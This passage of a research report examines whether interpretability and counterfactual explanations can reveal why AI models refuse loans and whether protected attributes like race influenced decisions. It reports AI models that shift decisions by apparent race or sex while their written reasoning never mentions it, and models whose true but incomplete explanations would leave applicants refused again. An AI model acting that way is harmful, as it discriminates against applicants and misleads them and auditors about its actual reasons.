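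Non-uniqueness occurs in language models as well as toy networks. Rai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen and others in which several circuits with little in common could support the same task in a language model. Ladner and Althoff cite a study by Paulo and Belrose which found that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Two teams with equally good tools could therefore start examining the same refusal with different sets of features.

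With larger models, researchers are also more tempted to look only for what they expect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes a graph to explain signs of distress in the output of Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in these studies. Another language model reduced the candidate neurons to a manageable number by selecting those related to apology and distress. The resulting graph shows that such neurons play a part, but not that they are the main cause. Similarly, someone who filtered the graph of a refusal for neurons related to "employment gap" would very probably find some, even if the gap was not the main reason for the refusal.

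These studies show that a mechanistic account can pass the usual checks and still be false. They don't show that accounts of frontier models are false, but nobody has published evidence that the problem goes away in those models. A bank with a legal duty to give true reasons therefore can't assume that an account is true because it passed the checks.

### Tests on loan files

Experiments could settle much of this, and the most informative would test explanations against known decision rules. One team could train a model to assess loan files by rules that only they know, such as refusing anyone with a gap of more than twelve months unless the letter mentions illness. Sharkey and colleagues discuss such models, called model organisms, as a way to check interpretability claims. A second team would receive the model and a few hundred refused files and would have to name the main reasons for each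 refusal. The files should be consecutive, not chosen, and any file the team couldn't explain should count as a failure. The first team would have to confirm by experiment that the model had learned the intended rules, because training can produce approximations of them instead.

A third team, with its own transcoders, could analyse the same files independently. The study should compare the reasons each team would put in a letter, since two accounts can use entirely different features and still agree that the employment gap mattered. The teams could then analyse reworded and reordered versions of each file, without knowing which versions came from the same file. Comparing the explanations of versions that left the model's own preference for refusal unchanged would show how stable the tools are, while versions that changed the preference would show how stable the model is.

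For models without planted rules, each account should include predictions, written down before testing, of what will happen when someone edits the file or suppresses a group of features. A useful control, from *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), is to suppress a random set of features of the same size, in the same layers, from outside the groups that researchers have labelled. If suppressing the random set turns the refusal into an approval as often as suppressing the "employment gap" group does, the label does not explain the refusal. The predictions should also be more accurate than those of someone who can only edit the file and rerun the model, because otherwise the bank has no reason to pay for the mechanistic account.

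The results would have to distinguish clear refusals from borderline ones. If separate teams named the same main reasons for nine in ten borderline applicants, and those reasons matched the planted rules, a bank could reasonably put them in a refusal letter. If the teams agreed only on applicants any lender would have refused, the method would work mainly for those with the weakest grounds to contest a refusal.

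## Whether interpretability can show that a protected attribute influenced a decision

Some refused applicants suspect that the bank rejected them for a reason it isn't allowed to use, such as their race. Interpretability looks better suited to testing this suspicion than to explaining the whole refusal, because researchers know what to look for, can write pairs of files that differ only in that attribute, and don't have to explain the rest of the decision. But a model can represent an applicant's race without using it, and representing it isn't illegal. It is hard to prove that the model used race, and to prove that it did so in a particular applicant's case.

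### Treatment, impact and proxies

In American law, a lender is liable for disparate treatment if it treats people differently because of a protected attribute, such as race or sex. It can also be liable for disparate impact if it applies a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a bank might refuse everyone who has been in their job for less than two years. If that rule disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and a less harmful rule would have predicted repayment equally well, the bank could be liable even if it did not intend to discriminate.

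In disparate treatment cases, courts often ask whether the attribute was a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. A loan refusal can have several but-for causes. If an applicant would have got the loan with a higher income, and would also have got it if she had been white, both her income and her race were but-for causes. If the bank would have refused her whatever her race, race was not a but-for cause, even if it counted against her. Parts of employment law require only proof that race was a motivating factor.

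Proxies make it harder to distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. A proxy is a neutral-looking piece of information, such as a postcode, that correlates with a protected attribute. A manager who wants fewer Black borrowers can use postcodes to decide where to lend. A model can also learn in training that borrowers in certain postcodes default more often, even if nobody at the bank thought about race.

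### The April 2026 rule

Regulation B allowed for claims of both kinds until 21 July 2026, when a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had published on 22 April removed disparate impact from it. Under the new commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral criteria are lawful unless they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on a protected basis.

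Even under the rule, disparate impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws, as the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A fair housing group has sued in Washington to overturn the rule, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second suit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. European law still prohibits indirect discrimination, its rough equivalent of disparate impact.

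For an ordinary American loan, though, evidence of how the lender reached its decision seems to matter more under the new rule. Under the old version, a claimant could start from approval statistics and never look at the model. Now she has to show that the lender treated her differently. Opponents warned the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model decides. The CFPB replied that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain illegal, and it left the courts to decide what evidence is enough.

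The new commentary refers to a person's intention, which weakens this argument for mechanistic evidence. Researchers might show that the bank's model inferred race from names and marked people down for it, but the bank could answer that nobody designed it to. The claimant's best reply is that a model that infers race and uses it in a decision isn't applying a neutral criterion. The CFPB says that directly considering a protected attribute when assessing an application would typically be disparate treatment. It seems unsettled whether that covers an inference inside a model that no employee asked for or knew about.

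A simpler way to show different treatment is to change the name on the file and run the model again. The claimant's expert can do this without access to the model's internals.

### Swapping names

Economists developed this test by sending employers fictitious CVs that differed only in whether the name was more common among Black or white Americans. With a model, the tester can submit both versions of every file and count the pairs in which the decision changes. If the model approves $b$ files only under the first name and $c$ only under the second, McNemar's test compares the two counts:

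$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if names made no difference on average. Files on which both names get the same answer do not affect the value.

The study closest to the refused loan is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and had Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, approve or deny each one. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decision changed with the name in only 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the white-associated name and 10 favoring the Black-associated name.

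Results are less even for other models and tasks. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model proposed characteristics that might matter, wrote versions of each file with and without them, and checked whether the tested model cited them in its reasoning. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, five of seven models favoured women by about 2 or 3 percentage points without citing gender in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often in one version of the test. The law protects men and white applicants too, so these differences would also be a legal problem for a lender.

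A good result in one setting also does not guarantee a good result in another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs with changed names and asked whether to interview each candidate. With short prompts that warned against bias, the racial gap in four open models was under 2 points. When the researchers kept the warnings but added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in one of the models, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

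### Representing race and using it

The easiest way for researchers to look for race inside a model is to train a linear probe, like DeepMind's classifier for harmful prompts, on activations from people whose race they know:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ holds the activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts race well on new files, the activations contain information about race.

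Language models often represent a patient's race even when the text never mentions it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied hospital discharge notes in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. They ran the notes through two Gemma 2 models and trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features to predict race. The most predictive feature in each model was one for African-American identity. In the 9-billion-parameter model, when one Black and one white patient were compared, that feature was more active for the Black patient about 72% of the time. It responded to the words "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

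Finding that a probe can detect race in a model's activations is disturbing, but it doesn't show that race affected any decision. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence that interpretability papers often conflate: evidence that activations correlate with a behaviour, that changing the activations changes the behaviour, and that a particular change would have altered the output in a specific case. A probe provides only the first kind, but a refused applicant needs the third to show that race affected their own outcome.

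Steering provides the second kind. Ahsan and Wallace turned up the African-American feature and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up the features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

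Tripathy and Buckmann steered their mortgage model in a similar way. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions of each file, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white-associated names. In the middle layers, this turned almost every approval into a denial. Steering the activations for denied applicants with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had very little effect. In a control experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group, the effect was much weaker. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry was reversed.

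The paper concludes that testing outputs is not enough, because a model that looks fair may still hold information that could make it unfair. This is a reasonable warning about future use but poor evidence about past decisions, since the steering added 40 times the average difference between two names, and no applicant's file contains that. Without steering, the same model gave nearly equal approval rates. A court that heard only about the steering might well conclude that the model discriminated, although the experiment shows only that someone could make it discriminate.

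### Taking the direction out

Researchers come closer to showing use when they remove the information and see what changes. They first find a direction for race by subtracting the average activations for one group from those for the other, then scale it to length 1 and call it $u$. They can then take it out of any activation vector $h$ by projection:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The product $h \cdot u$ measures how far the activations point in the race direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. If the model was using this part of the activations, removing it should change the model's decisions.

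Setting the component to zero can damage a model, because zero may be far from any value the model normally has there. Karvonen and Marks found that it left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. They set the component to a neutral value $m$ instead, halfway between the averages of the two groups:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - m)\,u$$

If white-associated names average 5 in this direction and Black-associated names average 1 (invented figures), every candidate gets the midpoint, 3. The researchers did this for race and gender at every token and layer. They derived the directions from short synthetic texts and tested them on the real CVs.

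The intervention reduced gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5 in every case, and generally to below 1. The models lost only 0.1 to 3.7 points on a standard test of general knowledge, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the smaller gaps. This is the best evidence that interpretability can show that a protected attribute influenced a realistic decision, though it comes from open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The commercial models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, also developed gaps, but the researchers had to test them without access to their internals.

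The models' own explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either one.

### A thousand files

Suppose an expert tests the bank's model on 1,000 loan files (the numbers are invented). The model approves 62% of the files with white-associated names and 58% with Black-associated names. After the expert removes the race direction, the difference shrinks to 0.5 percentage points.

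The 4-point gap means 40 more approvals, but more than 40 decisions may have changed. If 55 files were approved only under the white-associated name and 15 only under the other name, McNemar's test statistic is 21.7, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the counts were 340 and 300, the gap would still be 4 points, but the statistic would be only 2.4. The model would be reacting erratically to names, and the expert couldn't say that it favoured one group.

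In the first case, removing the direction eliminated 3.5 of the 4 points, so most of the effect probably passed through whatever that direction represents. Before saying so, the expert should check the overall approval rate and the effect of removing a random direction of the same size. If the model now approved only 5% of all applicants, the gap would have shrunk because so few people in any group were approved. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in models that grade other models' answers, included a random-direction control when it steered its models. The random direction had at most a tenth of the effect of the bias direction. Even then, the paper claims only that the bias direction is enough to shift the scores, not that it is the only route by which bias reaches them.

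With those checks done, the expert could fairly say that, across the 1,000 files, the model treated the two groups of names differently and that a representation related to race was largely responsible. It is harder to say whether the name changed the decision for a particular applicant. The model refused 420 files under Black-associated names and would have approved 55 of them under the other name. If nothing more is known about a refused applicant with a Black-associated name, the chance that the applicant's name made the difference is about 13%.

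The expert can do better by running the applicant's own file with several dozen names from each group. Suppose the model refuses when its score for "approve" is lower than its score for "refuse". For this applicant, "approve" might score 0.2 lower than "refuse" with Black-associated names and 0.1 higher with white-associated ones. The name then decided the outcome, which is what but-for causation requires. For another applicant, "approve" might score 2.0 lower with Black-associated names and 1.7 lower with white-associated ones. The name makes the same 0.3 difference, but the model would have refused her anyway. If the model picks its answer partly at random, the result may be even less clear, for example a 40% chance of approval under one set of names and 55% under the other.

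None of this requires access to the model's activations. Removing the race direction from the activations for her file would add limited evidence if it turned the refusal into an approval. The direction is an average over many other files, and in hers it might also encode information about her neighbourhood or writing style. In addition, 15 applicants in the example did better with a Black-associated name, so an effect that is clear for the group can be reversed for an individual.

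The mortgage study contains the reverse situation. The two groups had almost the same approval rate, yet 12 applicants lost their approval when a Black-associated name replaced a white-associated one. Each of them might have a but-for case against a lender whose statistics look perfect. (Some of the 12 might also have lost it on a swap between two white-associated names, which the expert would have to test.)

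### Attributes spread over a whole file

Names are the easiest sign of ethnicity to test, but swapping the name in a loan file leaves other possible signs in place, such as a postcode, a previous employer, a school, money sent abroad, or the applicant's English. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, three models favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English, by 2 to 5 points, and two favoured a formal tone. Neither English proficiency nor tone is a protected attribute, but both could easily serve as proxies for national origin.

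Interpretability has produced one encouraging result on this question. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. They paired two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, with Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities and have roughly similar standing. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Removing the race direction, which the researchers had found without using any colleges, left only a small gap. The models therefore seem to have treated the college partly as a sign of race. Swapping colleges alone could not have shown this, because colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach.

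The clinical study is much less encouraging. In a simple task, writing an imaginary case of cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time, and switching off the African-American feature lowered this to 46%. Ahsan and Wallace then turned to more realistic tasks, such as looking for signs of a condition in a patient's notes. They changed only the stated race, and the models' answers shifted by a small but statistically significant amount. To find out how much of an answer came from each race feature, they estimated

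$$E = \sum_t \big( m(x) - m(x \mid z_t = 0) \big)$$

where $m(x)$ is how far the model prefers "yes" to "no" on the notes $x$, and $z_t$ is the feature's activity at token $t$. This is close to tracing race in an attribution graph, which nobody seems to have published for a lending decision. The largest effect was about 0.07. Switching off all seven or nine race features changed the models' preference by less than 3%, and in three of the five tests it left the racial gap where it was.

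Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes race may be mixed up with clinical concepts. If so, someone reading a graph would have to decide whether an active feature for hypertension, for example, was medical information or a proxy for race. The same problem would arise in a loan file with features for irregular income or an unstable address.

Later work suggests how this can happen. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for a person's apparent expertise, and moving candidates along it reliably changed whether models would hire them. A model might lower its estimate of someone's competence because of their name and then decide based on that estimate alone, in which case removing the race direction in a late layer would not undo the effect of the name. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), models guessed patients' race from indirect cues such as language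 or country. Intervening on neurons tied to explicit racial terms eliminated the most common wrong guess, but intervening on those tied to the indirect cues left some of the bias in place.

A model might also never form a representation of race at all. It could count 50 details slightly against an applicant, each of them commoner among Black applicants, and produce a large gap in approvals with nothing in the middle for a researcher to remove. Under the new Regulation B this would be lawful unless someone intended it. Where disparate impact still counts, the obvious evidence is approval rates by group, and for those the bank has to know applicants' actual ethnicity. American lenders generally may not ask, with exceptions such as mortgages. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus on AI now gives companies a legal basis for processing sensitive data, under safeguards, when they need it to detect and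 correct bias. That covers ethnic origin and religion. (Sex and age were never in the GDPR's special categories, so companies didn't need the new provision for them.)

### When a test finds nothing

A bank accused of discrimination will want to use these methods in its defence, but failing to find a protected attribute is much weaker evidence than finding one. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers of their model with sparse autoencoders and found no features for race, although steering had shown that the model held this information and that it could change decisions. They suspect that the information is spread over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small. An expert who had used only the autoencoders would have wrongly reported that the model didn't represent race. Since two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features,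 the bank could also keep training new ones until one had no feature for race.

Removing a direction has a similar weakness, because the projection removes only what lies along a single line. If approvals don't change, the model may not be using race, or it may be using a part of the representation outside that line.

Name swaps can also miss bias. In the mortgage study, 22 decisions changed, and the split would have had to be at least 17 to 5, a gap of 0.8 points, to count as significant. The test could easily have missed a gap of half a point, which would mean 500 extra refusals for every 100,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group. Testers also find only the effects of details that somebody thought to vary. The behavioural method does have a known success rate, since Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 secret biases in a model's instructions and their software detected 34. Nobody has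 published a comparable figure for interpretability tools on loan files.

### Whether race can be changed by itself

Every method described here depends on comparing an applicant with a version of the same applicant who differs only in race. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, argued in a 2019 law review article that no such comparison exists. In her view, race can't be changed while the rest of a person stays the same, because it consists largely of how a society has treated and classified people. That treatment also shapes where they live, what they earn and what others infer from their names. Choosing what to hold constant therefore involves a judgement about what race is and which differences are fair.

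Automated tests can have difficulty isolating the effect of a protected attribute. In one variation from Arcuschin and colleagues, an applicant called Miguel Garcia belongs to a Hindu organisation. If the model treats him oddly, it might be reacting to his religion or to the unusual combination of name and religion. Their quality check removed 42% of the characteristics that the software had proposed, because the edits changed too much else.

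Name swaps can still be useful despite her objection. A claimant has to prove that the lender would have treated this application differently if it had signalled another race, not what her life would have been like as a white woman, and a name swap tests that fairly directly. The objection is more damaging when the expert calls the result "the effect of race", because names also signal class, age and region.

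The same problem applies to the race direction, and interpretability offers no way around it. If the Black-associated names in the researchers' texts also suggest lower incomes, the direction will partly represent income, and removing it will remove some of the model's information about income. Karvonen and Marks treat the success of their intervention as their strongest evidence that models inferred race from colleges, but that inference depends on the direction mostly representing race. A sceptic could ask them to find directions for class and region too, and to show that removing those has less effect.

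### What only the inside of the model could prove

A court would hardly need interpretability to test a claim that a model treats two sets of names differently. Swapping the names and comparing the model's decisions takes less work and is easier to explain to a judge. Mechanistic evidence becomes useful when both sides agree that some neutral detail changed the outcome but disagree about why.

Suppose the refused applicant's postcode counted against her. The bank says the model has learned which areas have falling house prices, while she says it has learned which areas are Black. Her expert could look for pairs of postcodes with similar house prices but different racial makeup, which might settle the dispute. But such pairs can be scarce, and for a detail like the wording of a letter there may be none.

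An expert with access to the activations could test the two stories. The expert would use texts that contain no postcodes to find one direction in the activations for race and another for house prices. If her postcode moved the activations along the race direction, and blocking that movement alone turned the refusal into an approval, her story would have strong support. Blocking movement along the house-price direction or a random direction should then make little difference. The court should want the expert to have written down these predictions before the test, and the bank's own expert to have repeated the test on her file. The college experiment is the closest anyone has come to this test, but it measured averages over many candidates.

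Even a perfect result would not prove that anyone at the bank intended the effect. For that, she would need emails, minutes, or an account of who chose to give the model postcodes and what they expected. But if the bank's own auditors report a mechanistic finding that the model uses postcodes as a proxy for race, and the bank keeps using the model unchanged, it can no longer say that nobody knew. That knowledge would still not be enough under the new commentary, which requires intention.

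## Whether explanations help affected people understand and contest decisions

Few people who are refused a loan will hire an expert to examine the model, and most will have only the bank's letter. The letter might make them feel informed, help them understand the decision, persuade them that it was fair, or help them get it reversed. Researchers can test understanding by asking applicants what the model would do with a slightly different application. Studies often measure one of these four outcomes and draw conclusions about another. But a false explanation can make an applicant feel well informed, and someone who fully understands a refusal may still think it unfair.

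In law, an explanation matters most for what people can do with it. The Court of Justice tied the European right to an explanation to contesting the decision. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), American adverse action notices mainly aim to help consumers improve their credit or fix errors, and to discourage discrimination. Some analysts it cites think people can rarely act on the notices.

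### Feeling informed and judging a decision fair

Making people feel better informed is fairly easy. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of the kind data scientists use to explain models, with and without a plain-language text that GPT-5.6 Sol had written about each chart. Across seven decision scenarios, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. People who had seen the fewest such charts before gained the most. But the researchers didn't test whether anyone understood the models better, so a fluent text that misdescribed the chart might have raised the ratings just as much.

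Judgements of fairness depend on more than the explanation. In 2018, Binns and colleagues showed people hypothetical decisions about loans, insurance and promotions, with several styles of explanation. One style listed how much each input mattered, and another cited a similar past case. Style affected how fair people found a decision mainly when they saw several styles. People who saw only one responded more to the scenario. A refused applicant normally gets only one explanation, so its style may matter less in practice than side-by-side comparisons suggest.

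In a 2023 study using a loan scenario, Yurrita and colleagues found that explanations improved people's view of the information they received, and that a chance to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study, in which explanations narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. A bank could benefit from that effect even if its automated decisions were unfair.

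Other studies measure which feedback people prefer. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a bank refuses a 57-year-old customer called Cora a loan of $14,318, and participants choose which of two pieces of feedback is more useful to her. One says that the bank would have refused her even if she had asked for $1,397, and the other adds "because your Age is 57". The longer version could give Cora grounds for a complaint, since American law restricts how lenders use age. But participants' choices don't show what a customer would manage to do with either version.

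### Comparing types of explanation

Counterfactual explanations, the type that the Court of Justice singled out, have not clearly done better than other types in tests of understanding. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared feature lists, rules and counterfactuals in a loan task. People who saw counterfactuals understood the explanations less well than people who saw feature lists (p = 0.015). However, these participants seem to have been deciding on other people's loans. A statement of what would have changed the AI's advice is more useful to an applicant than to someone deciding on the loan, who wants to know whether the advice is sound and may find the statement distracting.

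*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) examines recourse, meaning a change the affected person can make to turn a refusal into an approval. When a refusal had a single reason, the short reason codes that American lenders use helped people obtain recourse as often as counterfactuals did. This supports the American practice of giving reason codes, though refusals with a single reason are the easy case.

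There are many ways to generate counterfactuals, but researchers have done little testing with users to find out which best helps people change an outcome (Ma and Rundensteiner, 2024). None of the experiments above followed people through a real appeal, and nobody seems to have counted how many studies do.

### Many counterfactuals for one refusal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as an answer to the GDPR in 2017. They wanted something that a lay person could use and that a company could produce without opening the model. Software searches for the smallest change to the file that reverses the decision:

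$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = \text{approve}$$

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an applicant's file that would have changed the model's decision. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) points out that a counterfactual explains a decision, whereas a list of important features explains a score. For example, a short credit history might lower an applicant's score without being enough to account for a refusal.

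One refusal usually has many counterfactuals. The bank might have approved the applicant with 400 euros more in monthly income, with another year in the job, or with a smaller loan. Which change is smallest depends on the distance function $d$, and there is no natural rate for converting euros of income into months of employment, so somebody has to choose one.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that the choice of counterfactual matters most when someone wants to contest a decision. To improve their next application, applicants need to know about things they can change, such as savings. Grounds for overturning the last decision usually involve things that should not have counted, such as race or sex, which applicants can't easily change. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes. In one of their examples,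 an employer's model would have accepted Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. If the employer mentions only the experience, the explanation is true but omits Kenji's strongest ground for contesting the decision.

Checking for such cases takes more than one rerun per attribute. Huang and Grote note that changing an applicant's race alone or sex alone might leave a rejection in place when changing both would reverse it. Even if each attribute has only two values, there are 7 combinations to try with three protected attributes and 1,023 with ten. They propose letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The applicant with the employment gap could then ask what the model would have done without the gap. This seems practical because a rerun takes little compute, although a bank would worry about people using the answers to game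 its model.

People can also read more into a counterfactual than it contains. Someone who learns that earning 400 euros more would have been enough will assume that 500 would be too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that such assumptions can be false when a model's boundary between approvals and refusals is complicated. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, add that a counterfactual tells people what would have to be different but not how to achieve it. An applicant who changes jobs to earn the extra 400 euros resets their time in the job to zero, which may hurt the application more than the added income helps. The bank may also have replaced its model by the time they reapply, and *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites evidence that counterfactuals for one model may not hold for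 another that is equally good.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more pessimistic about using any standard explanation to contest a decision. Suppose the applicant discovers that asking for a larger loan would have improved their chances. That is odd enough to suggest that the model is wrong about somebody with a similar file, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about this applicant. They identify three kinds of evidence that should move a bank by its own standards:

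- the file contains an error, and correcting it would change the decision
- the bank ignored further information about the applicant that would have changed it
- other models with equally good support disagree about this applicant

If the model did not use the letter about caring for a dying parent, the letter could be evidence of the second kind. A mechanistic account might reveal an error of the first kind, but an applicant could find that error more easily in a list of the facts the model had extracted.

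### A true reason and a second refusal

An explanation can also be true and still not help the applicant. The clearest evidence is in Arunkumar's *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (November 2026). In one of its cases, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars admission under the federal rules. The language model Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family acts on this explanation by bringing its assets under the limit and applying again, it will still be rejected because of the home.

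Arunkumar defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that is sufficient for refusal by itself. Advice can work only if it touches every such reason:

$$\Delta \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every reason } R$$

$\Delta$ is the set of facts that the explanation cites and that the person could change without asking for something different. In the housing case, the reasons are {assets} and {home}. An explanation that cites only assets omits the home, so changing what it cites cannot help. If two reasons share a fact, changing that fact can remove both reasons.

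The study applied this test to seven sets of rules, covering access to computer systems and eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, when a refusal had two or more reasons, the person could almost never get approval by fixing just one. The exception was a system whose reasons all involved the person's role.

Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals. The usual test of such explanations is whether the reasons they give are correct. When a refusal had only one reason, this test scored 0.93 at picking out the explanations that could help, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a refusal had several reasons, it scored 0.49. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete, true reason, 37% would have left the person refused again. Language models acting as judges did little better when asked whether the reasons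 were correct, and gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations. The best judge scored 0.97 when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work.

Stronger models made the mistake much less often. In refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models cited enough of them that fixing those cited would make approval possible in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for open models of 8 to 21 billion parameters. With four or more independent reasons, the frontier average fell to 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate for all the weaker models, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

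These figures come from a lenient test, since an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it doesn't suggest. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, the changes they recommended worked in only 8% to 56% of cases.

The frontier results give a bank little reassurance, because those models had the rules in the prompt. A bank whose model learned its own factors in training has no list of rules to supply. When Arunkumar tested the strongest open model, Gemma-4-31B, without the rules, its success rate fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

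Arunkumar counted every possible combination of facts equally, so the study doesn't show how often real loan refusals have several reasons. Applicants can also recover more easily under a points score than under hard limits, because someone who is four points short can make them up on any line with enough points still available. The problem arises when a model would refuse on either of two grounds alone, such as a low income or a long gap. An attribution graph could be more informative here than removing one ground at a time, since it might show that both contributed to "refuse". But if the bank's letter then mentions only the stronger ground, it will be faithful to the computation and still useless to the applicant, for contesting the decision as well as for recourse. An applicant who proves that the gap never existed would still be refused because of the low income.

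Regulation B's commentary could make this worse because it states that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Arunkumar points out that a lender could follow this guidance and omit a further reason that is enough for refusal by itself. Sometimes an honest letter would tell the applicant that nothing they can do will help, because the refusal rests partly on something like immigration status. The study didn't test whether models' explanations include this.

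### Showing circuits to beginners

All of this concerns explanations in ordinary terms. Little research has shown the output of mechanistic interpretability to people who don't work on it. The most relevant study, *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), describes ELIA, a web application that analyses OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and displays the results on three pages. The first page is a heatmap of how much each input word affected the output, the second is a three-dimensional map that places the prompt among different types of task, and the third is a circuit graph built with a small transcoder. On every page, a second AI model takes the display as input and writes a plain-language account of it.

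Eighteen computer science undergraduates spent about an hour trying all three pages. Most were novices or intermediate users of language models. They rated each page and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. Novices got 95% right on average, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between experience and score, and concluded that the system lowered the barriers to understanding.

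The scores are encouraging, but the study can't show that the written accounts produced them, because every participant had the accounts and there was no comparison group. The questions may also have been easy, and when nearly all answers are correct, experience can make little difference to the scores. With 18 participants, the correlation of 0.30 is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a strong positive one (roughly −0.2 to 0.7). The participants were also computer science students, who are very different from the average loan applicant.

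The interviews may be more informative than the scores. The main circuit graph often overwhelmed users because it showed too much at once. They preferred displays they could explore, such as a tool for following one feature's connections. They also frequently relied on the person running the session to explain what they were looking at, and an applicant reading a letter at home would not have that help.

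ELIA checks its own accounts for accuracy, and 96% to 98% of the claims on the circuit page passed. The software compares claims about numbers and labels with the data. The same model that wrote the account judges broader claims under fixed rules. In one published example, it approved the statement that high activity in the late layers suggests the model is confident in its answer, because late layers generally put together the final output. That is a general point about models, not evidence about that prompt. If a bank's letter said that the model had been "confident" in refusing, an applicant might well decide not to appeal.

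### Trust without cause

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people could switch to an AI's suggestion after seeing it. Those with no experience of AI switched after a text explanation in 76.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text was very persuasive but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience switched in 51.1% of cases when the suggestion was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people similarly took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

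Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems that people couldn't check for themselves. They divided 125 high school graduates into five groups of 25 and gave each person eight hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The table shows the share of answers that people accepted in three of the groups. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

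| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

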